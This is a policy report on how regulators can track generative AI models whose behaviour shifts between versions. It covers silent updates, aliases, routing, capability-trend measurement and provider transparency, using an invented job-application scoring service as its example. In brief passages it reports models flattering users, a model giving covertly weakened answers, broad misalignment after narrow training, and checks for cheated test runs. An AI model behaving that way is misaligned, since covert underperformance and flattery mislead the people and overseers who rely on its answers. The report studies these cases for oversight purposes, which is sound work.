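# How governments should oversee generative AI systems whose behaviour changes between versions

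## What changes between versions of a model, and why that troubles a regulator

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images or other material in response to a request. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. These companies replace or alter their models many times a year, often without changing the name that customers see. A test, audit or legal approval covers a model as it was on one day, and that version may soon be out of use. A government overseeing these systems therefore has to find out which version is in use, whether it still behaves like the tested version, and which changes require a new review.

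The *provider* develops a model and offers it to others. The *deployer* is an organisation that uses the provider's model in its own product or decisions, and the *user* is the person who sends requests to the resulting system. A *regulator* is a public body with legal powers over some of these parties. An *outside evaluator*, such as a university group or specialist nonprofit, tests models without working for the provider.

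This report's running example is an invented public employment service that fills vacancies for employers. It receives more applications than its staff can read, so it rents a model from a provider. For each application, the service's software sends the model the job description and the applicant's letter and CV, and the model returns a score from 0 to 100 with a two-sentence reason. Staff read every application that scores 70 or more and skim the rest. Before launch, the service ran 2,000 old applications through the model, compared the scores with its staff's original decisions, and filed the results with its regulator. The service is the deployer and its staff are the users. The applicants are neither and never see the model, though they have the most to lose from it.

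### How a model produces an answer

A trained model is made up of *weights*, numbers learned during training, and a large model has billions of them. Software splits the application into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses them and the weights to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the next step, in which the software sets aside the improbable tokens and picks one of the others at random. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

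Several other parts shape the result. The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a service's operator gives the model before the user's message; here it would explain how to score an application. Retrieval searches for documents, such as the job description, and adds them to the request. Tools let the model take actions such as searching the web. A *safety classifier* is a separate program that screens requests or answers and can block them. A router decides which model, or which group of servers, handles a request.

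*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to a generative AI system into layers. The model layer covers the weights, including the numerical precision at which a host stores them. The system layer covers prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and the amount of computing each answer may use. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API (the interface through which other organisations' software calls the model), and switches between models mid-conversation. In Abraham and Bucknall's reading, existing rules apply mostly to the weights, while many of the changes happen elsewhere.

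A one-line change to a system prompt can make an AI product worse. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but after users complained, the company ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The same account describes two other changes from that spring: a lower default for how long the model reasons before it answers, and a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for an hour. None of these changes affected customers who called the models directly through the API. An employment service running its own software on the API would have noticed nothing, while another agency using the packaged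 assistant might have had a month of worse results from the same model.

Classifiers can change which model answers. When a user sends a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, classifiers check it first, and a blocked request may go to a less capable Claude Opus model instead. The checks cover files, search results and everything else that enters the model, as Anthropic explains on its help pages, so text that the user never typed can set one off. Biology is among the sensitive subjects, and Anthropic lists an update to that classifier on 6 August 2026, under an unchanged model name. A virologist's CV could conceivably trip it. Two virologists with the same record, one applying on 5 August and the other on the 7th, might then get their scores from different models. (In Claude's own apps the switch is automatic and comes with a notice. API customers have to set it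 up themselves.)

Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5, at its launch, gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, and that users had no way to tell. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page *system card*, a provider's published report on a model's tests and safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes several outside organisations that could not fully test the model because some of their prompts were refused or sent to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

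Routing in ChatGPT works similarly. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had picked. According to a statement by OpenAI's Nick Turley, reproduced in Willison (2025), ChatGPT switches models message by message and tells users which model is active when they ask.

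A model's answers can also change because of faults in the systems that run it. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. A routine change in how it distributed requests among servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Two more bugs overlapped with it. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other could exclude the most probable next token, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. If the misrouting had been random, a spot check of 100 requests at the 0.8% rate would have had roughly a 45% chance of including no misrouted request. But a user whose request was misrouted once was likely to have it happen again, so a clean check by one customer was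 poor evidence about the answers another was getting.

### Three kinds of version change

**A new model under a new name** is the easiest case. OpenAI's *Changelog* records GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. These releases don't affect the employment service, which can test the new model, compare it with the old one, and decide whether to switch. But it can't keep the old model indefinitely, because providers retire old models. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI warned developers that it would remove three image models on 1 December. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists this notice and the replacement models. A deployer that stays with a fixed version can only postpone the change, but the extra months to prepare are valuable.

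**A new model behind an old name** is more awkward. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, whose identifier should always refer to it. An *alias* is a convenient name that the provider can point at successive snapshots. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest snapshot of that model. However, the format of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Anthropic dropped the dates from the next generation on, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot even though it has the same format as the earlier alias.

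OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` shows how quickly test results can become outdated. OpenAI recorded new snapshots behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. If the employment service had tested `chat-latest` on 1 July, its results would have described the running model for 36 days at most. The alias also changed meaning. In June it stood for the "Instant" model then used in ChatGPT, and in August for the latest model open to paying subscribers on two plans. OpenAI advises customers to use other names for serious work. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, the Chinese provider DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

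**Changes in how the same weights are served** leave the least trace. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model identifier stay fixed, but says that the router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks tokens can all change. It tells customers who see odd differences that such changes are the most likely cause. The host also matters, since Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq does not. A regulator who asks a deployer only which model it uses may therefore get a truthful answer that omits important details about how the model is served.

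Providers sometimes announce such changes. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a bug in how the models handled images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the employment service accepts photographed certificates and had tested GPT-6 Sol on its first day, it would have to test the model again. A *silent update* is a change that affects what users see but that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date. Abraham and Bucknall built a Silent Updates Scorecard to grade providers on what they disclose.

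### Why a small change in training can spread

Changing the weights can also affect behaviour the provider did not intend to change. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the desired answers more likely. Because no separate set of weights is reserved for job applications or small talk, an adjustment meant to change one kind of answer can change others too.

The clearest demonstration that changing a model's tone can also change its accuracy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote models' replies from real conversations in a friendlier tone, while trying to keep the content, and trained five models on the result. On factual and medical questions, the warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average, and the gap grew to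 11.9 points when the question came with an expression of sadness. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model's general knowledge score fell. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. To check whether training itself caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. Whether warmth would also affect how a model scores applications is untested. The worry is that a provider could make its model kinder for people who chat with it and, without anyone intending it, change how an employment service using that model scores letters that describe hardship.

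Something similar happened by accident at a commercial provider. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant for a single optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else. As the habit grew during training with the personality switched on, it grew in nearly the same proportion with it switched off. OpenAI suspects a loop in which text written by a model became training material for later ones. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did. Goblins are harmless and easy to count, but a slight shift in how a model weighs gaps in a CV could spread the same way and would be far harder to spot.

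Bad behaviour can also spread from one task to others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models to write insecure computer code and got disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. According to Nature Asia's summary, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions after the training and to none before. This is an extreme case because the training data were deliberately bad, so the 20% is not an estimate of the risk from a routine update. But data that look harmless can also have broad effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that training a model to hold one narrow stance also gave it a broader ideology.

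Researchers have possible explanations. One is that training produces a wholesale change of character more easily than a narrow exception. Another is that a model represents more features than it can keep separate, so strengthening one also strengthens those that overlap with it. As recently as November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* described the question as open. Until it is settled, nobody can work out from a description of the training what else will change, so testing is the only way to find out.

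With an ordinary software patch, by contrast, an engineer can read the lines that changed, follow which other parts of the program use them, and test those parts. Organisations that depend on outside software also usually receive it in numbered versions, which they test before choosing whether to adopt them. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) argues that hosted models break with that practice. Ordinary software also fails in surprising ways. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning got past human reviewers and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause. But the cause was in the code, and removing it ended the problem. OpenAI had to compare large amounts of model output to track down the goblins in it, and by then the next model was already in training.

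### The thing tested and the thing sold

Most product regulation assumes that the product on sale is the one that passed the test. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society's study of 143 model updates, draws a comparison with aircraft and medical devices, whose makers have to test again after a significant change. This works because a physical product mostly stays as it left the factory, and any alteration happens at a definite time. The provider of a hosted model keeps it on its own machines and sells access by the request, so every answer comes from whichever version is running at that moment. The link between the tested version and the running one, which Abraham and Bucknall call a chain of custody, rests on the provider's word.

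Even so, a frozen model is not the ideal. When OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026, it said the weights had not changed, and a regulator that required retesting after every such change would spend money to learn little. A rule that held GPT-6 Sol to its launch state would have preserved the image bug. But some updates make a model worse. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after the update made the model flatter its users.

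Suppose that the average score at the employment service falls by four points from one week to the next. The applicants may be weaker, or the service may have edited its own system prompt, and its logs should be enough to check both. If neither explains the fall, the regulator needs to know whether the provider moved an alias to a new snapshot or changed something around the same weights, and at what hour, which only the provider can tell it. The regulator also needs to know whether the 2,000 old applications still get the scores they got before launch and, if not, whose scores changed, because a four-point fall in the average could be a small drop for everybody or a large one for people with foreign diplomas. The provider has never seen those applications, so only the service can check this, and only if it kept them and runs them again. Finally, somebody has to establish which live applications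 went through the changed system, so that staff can read those themselves, and whether the service can still go back to the earlier version.

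## Estimating how fast capabilities are changing

The employment service can find out whether last week's change affected its scores. A ministry writing rules for all such services also has to estimate how much next year's models will differ from today's. If they differ a lot, a law may describe models that nobody uses by the time it takes effect. Ministries mostly get their estimates from panels of experts, and the panels rely on a small number of measurements.

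### Three expert bodies

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and more than 30 people write it. Advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comment on the drafts, as do AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but the writers decide the final text. The report draws on existing research and does not recommend policies.

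In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that capabilities are improving rapidly but unevenly. By then, coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier. They write that current trends are consistent with continued improvement up to 2030, but that a plateau or a dramatic acceleration is also plausible. This is a fair account of what was known, but it gives people drafting rules no date to work from. The second edition also drops bias and privacy, which the first covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. The employment service's regulator can use it to learn how fast the best models are improving, but will need other sources on whether they treat applicants fairly.

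The first International AI Safety Report was completed on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note about them. In October 2025 the team began issuing shorter Key Updates because one report a year could not keep up (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). The first update relied heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Since the start of the year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. The best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to 25%. Most of the gains came without larger training runs, which is a problem for laws that identify powerful models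 by their *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November 2025.

The United Nations has its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from all five UN regions. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva meeting of governments that it was meant to inform. The report's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with growing capabilities. That warning includes no figure for the speed of either, so it supports acting soon but doesn't help governments choose a deadline. The panel also points out that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Its next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, and it plans to publish thematic briefs on fast-moving issues before then.

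The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models itself, so its evidence can be more recent than that in a review of other people's papers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models and found that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Most of the tests are private, so outsiders have to trust the results. A newer report from the institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), is more about oversight than how fast capabilities are changing.

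When the *International AI Safety Report*, the UN panel and the UK institute all agree that progress is fast, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and, with the journalist Maria Ressa, signed the message that accompanied the UN panel's report. Staff of the UK institute help run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. Much of the evidence on pace also goes back to a single chart, which Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls a key reference for that report.

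### How a time horizon comes about

The chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It shows each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

METR's staff first collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. They then pay professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and average the times of those who succeed. Where they have no reliable timing, they use an expert's estimate. The model then tries every task six times, with tools and a limit on how much text it may produce. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. The whole exercise takes at least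 one or two weeks per model, much of it spent on restarts and repairs.

The results give a success rate for short tasks, long tasks and everything in between, and METR fits a curve through them:

`p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)`

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, *p* is the model's predicted chance of success, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1 and *p* is one half.

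A 50% success rate is a low standard for most official purposes, and the horizon is much shorter at higher rates. If *b* is 0.8, for illustration, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to an hour and three quarters, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about two minutes. An agency that wants a model to act without a human check should ask for the 99% figure, but that figure has the least evidence behind it. METR publishes the 80% figure but not the 99% one, because measuring it properly would take far more tasks, and very short ones.

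The measure describes how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human used for comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An experienced employee who knows the code would be faster.

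Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. If the points lie on a straight line, its slope gives the doubling time.

The estimated doubling time depends on which tasks and years go into it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that when METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 for mostly the same models, because older models did worse on the new set and newer ones did better. Errors in the human timings seem to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, redid the analysis with those timings treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change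 if METR happened to give its harder tasks to stronger professionals, but this has not been tested. Still, a government can trust the estimated doubling time more than the estimated horizon of any one model.

### METR's results for November 2026

By early 2026 METR had too few difficult tasks to measure the best models precisely. Estimating a model's horizon requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it completes, and these models were failing too few. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longer tasks in the enlarged set. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were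 unreliable.

METR then built a harder set of tasks and published the results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

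According to the second half of that publication's title, capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that timing one person on a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks, and a decent average requires several people. Most of the human times in the new set are therefore estimates, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

Progress is even harder to estimate on work without a checkable answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful, and in another exercise the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving at this kind of work too. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing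 evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But METR has only a few such tasks, and their scores depend on the scorer's judgement, so they can't establish a reliable trend.

Some of the best evidence never becomes public. METR's researchers spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. They estimated that scores on an Anthropic benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports. They thought AI had probably caused much of this acceleration but had no decisive proof. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Similarly,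 METR's chart gives a model's horizon only once the model is public. A government that relies on published measurements will always be somewhat behind what the companies know, and can't easily tell how far.

### A rule that takes 18 months to start

Suppose a parliament passes a rule today that takes effect in 18 months. If the 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times by then, a 32-fold increase to 864 hours, or nearly 22 working weeks.

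The condition matters a good deal, since METR's own data contain slower and faster trends.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2023, enlarged set | 131 days | 18-fold |
| November 2026 results | 3.6 months | 32-fold |
| Since 2024, enlarged set | 89 days | about 70-fold |

Even the slowest of these trends makes a large difference within the life of a single rule, so a legislator could hardly defend assuming no change at all. The fast trend could end. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, from early 2026, argued that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly shifting computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that shift can't continue once such training takes up a sizeable share of the budget. Growth of ten times a year means doubling every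 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

A 32-fold longer horizon need not mean 32 times the risk, partly because equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming they were. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that AI has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which one unit always means the same amount. He says scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not how many times better. If he's right, we can say that a model does tasks 32 times as long, but calling it "32 times as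 capable" has no clear meaning.

The harm also depends on which tasks the growth makes possible. The next table uses the earlier curve, again with *b* at 0.8, and raises the horizon from 27 to 864 hours.

| Time the task takes a person | Chance of success before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 96% | 99.7% |
| 200 hours (five working weeks) | 17% | 76% |
| 10,000 hours (about five working years) | 0.9% | 12% |

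These figures are illustrative, and the last row extrapolates far beyond anything METR has measured, but they show why no single multiplier can describe the change. If the harmful task is a half-hour job, the model could already do it, and the extra capability adds almost nothing. An organisation that relies on the model for half-hour jobs would even be safer, because failures become rarer. The five-week project changes most in absolute terms, from usually failing to usually succeeding. If that project is a break-in at a hospital, the regulator has a serious new problem, even though the chance of success rose by a factor of only about 4.5. Whether harm follows depends on who has access to the model and what safeguards are in place, which a time horizon does not measure.

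### How a benchmark wears out

METR could lengthen its tasks when the models caught up, but many benchmarks stop being informative, some within months. ARC-AGI-3 places players in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

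A test can't rank models if they all score about 0 or all score about 100. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 0 to about 100 in eight months, less than half the lead time of the rule above. A law that defined a powerful model by its score on such a test could be out of date before it took effect.

Astra's 100% came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and it scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The setup is the software that presents the task to the model and carries out its moves, and a better one can bring out abilities that a plainer one misses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A ministry comparing the two companies' models would therefore put Anthropic's ahead if it used the standard setup, but OpenAI's ahead if it used the best published scores. The standard setup allows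 a fairer comparison between models, while Astra's score on the adapted setup is closer to what a determined user could get out of it.

METR had a milder form of the same problem when it changed its testing software in January. On the same tasks, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The confidence intervals overlapped widely, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on the old software. When a score changes, a regulator should therefore check whether the tester changed anything before attributing the difference to the provider.

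### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can consider factors that no test measures, such as cost, law and employers' habits, and they generally expect slower change than the METR chart might suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. In spring 2026 it asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert's middle date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

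These dates are compatible with a 27-hour horizon in software because the definition covers every occupation, so one lagging occupation would delay the milestone, while METR's tasks come from a few technical fields. The median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. A 26-year range could help a government plan its universities or pensions, but it is little help in choosing between a start date in 2027 and one in 2028.

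The same experts have underestimated the speed of progress on nearer-term questions. The institute asked them for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart at 3.1 hours. (That is also about six times the half hour in February's *International AI Safety Report*, if "reliably" in that report means about 80% of the time.) Progress was also faster than experts expected in an earlier round of the survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are among the most famous in mathematics,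 and one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026. That doesn't make the 60% forecast a mistake, but the proof came about one year into a forecast period of about fifteen.

Predicting faster progress does not always make a forecast more accurate. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software were far too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast. The tasks have changed since, so the comparison is loose, but her January forecast has held up better than her March revision. The Opus 4.6 result was a single measurement from a nearly saturated test, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and was probably weaker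 evidence than it seemed at the time.

Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A minister who consults only one adviser will not see that disagreement. Murphy and colleagues add that most of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. Company heads can see unreleased models, but they also have products and shares to sell, so it is not obvious which group to trust more.

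### From tests to real work

Writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the METR chart gives a badly misleading picture of ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have released figures on how their models perform on tasks from their own staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these figures with the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The internal figures were 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine at Google, according to Faisal. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation. If that holds up, the 32-fold calculation is too high for this kind of work, whatever its starting point.

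Naam calculated these ratios himself, and there are reasons to discount them. METR hadn't measured the models directly, so he compared the companies' figures with horizons inferred from a different index. Some of the tasks that staff set may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection he addresses. But others have found a gap in the same direction. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tried six models on the group's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the group's standard for employees, although two were at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

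METR gives much the same explanation as its critics. Its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, which involve other people, unwritten knowledge and results that no program can score, and models do worse as tasks get messier. Even a model that could do a job may take years to affect it. Bengio and colleagues noted in their account of the first Key Update that people need time to fit AI into their work and researchers need time to measure the results. They saw widespread use at that point, but only limited effects on the labour market as a whole.

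How much this should reassure a government depends on the use. An employment service has to buy a model, test it and train its staff before using it to score job applicants. Scoring applicants is also a matter of judgement, where METR has the least evidence. A longer horizon in software is weak evidence of whether next year's model will read a letter of application better than this year's, so a regulator of hiring would do better to rely on tests with real applications. Criminals can use a new model to attack a computer network without going through procurement, and they can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked. METR's measure is also most relevant to cybersecurity, which is one of the fields METR draws its tasks from. An 18-month wait before a rule starts is therefore much harder to justify for cyberattacks than for the scoring of job applications.

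## Establishing which version is in use

Suppose an applicant complains in November about a score of 64 that the employment service's model gave her in March. An inspector has to find out which version of the model produced the score, whether anybody had tested that version, and what rules the provider had set for its use at the time.

### From a score to the rules behind it

The service's log should contain the identifier of the snapshot that gave the score of 64. The inspector can use it to look for a system card with test results for the same snapshot. The inspector also needs the provider's usage policy as it stood in March, which might have required a person to review every hiring decision. If the log contains only an alias, or the card covers a family of models without naming a snapshot, the published test results may be for a different version from the one that scored her.

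Abraham and Bucknall published their Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026 to find out how far an outsider can follow this chain. They answered 29 questions about each of nine providers, using public documents and ordinary API access. The questions cover version names, change logs, differences between chatbot and API, model retirement, the link between safety tests and running versions, the reproducibility of answers, and outside monitoring. The average provider got 16.4 of 37 points, or 44.4%.

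That average is of limited use to an inspector, because a provider can earn points for giving long notice before it retires a model even if the chain is broken. The answers to individual questions are more informative.

| What an outsider needs | Providers that offer it |
|---|---|
| API identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
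| Safety test results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the tested snapshot | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to tie an API response to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to particular versions | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but they don't give outsiders a way to connect those results to the model customers are using.

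Anthropic comes closest to publishing evaluations that describe the model on sale. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the model's API name refers only to that snapshot. However, some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but those figures don't describe the model on sale.

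An inspector who gets the name `claude-opus-4-7` back from the API can find the card for Opus 4.7. Abraham and Bucknall still gave Anthropic no point for tying responses to evaluations, because Anthropic itself supplies the name and nobody outside the company can check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it match the tested ones. Their scoring notes are worded more loosely and require only a public connection between the model and an evaluation, so another rater might have given Anthropic the point. The zero for usage policies seems less serious, because these policies apply to a provider's whole service and the inspector could use a dated archive to find the one in force in March.

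One person did all the scoring for the Scorecard. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not rescore the providers. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people independently scored 13 companies on 100 questions and disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 answers. At that rate, a second rater of the Scorecard would have differed from the first on about three questions per provider, which could easily reorder the top three (OpenAI with 23 points, Cohere with 22 and Anthropic with 20). The scores of zero are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall went back through documentation and archived pages looking for counterexamples.

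A low score also means only that public evidence is missing. Meta came last with 8 points, partly because its API was open only to a preview group or a waiting list during part of the study. A regulator with legal powers can demand internal records that outsiders cannot see, so the Scorecard is a better guide to what the employment service can find out for itself than to what its regulator could.

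### Where two names lead

OpenAI's GPT-5 has a forty-page system card, with safety scores by category for several variants. Suppose the employment service used GPT-5 in March and logged the identifier `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The inspector opens the card and finds results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, with no dated identifier beside either. Given the date in the log, this may well have been the launch version, but the inspector can't confirm which results belong to it. If OpenAI had printed the dated identifier next to each set of results, the inspector would have known which to read, though they would still have had to trust OpenAI that the identifier was correct.

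DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases under the name `deepseek-chat`, from 17 May 2024 to 1 December 2025. A release lasted about nine weeks on average, but V3-0324 lasted five months and V3.1-Terminus one week. DeepSeek published a name and date for each, so an inspector who knows the day of a request can usually work out the release, even if the deployer logged only `deepseek-chat`. Finding a safety test for that release is harder, because the entries contain benchmark scores and new features but no safety results. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at an eleventh model and announced that it would discontinue the name in July.

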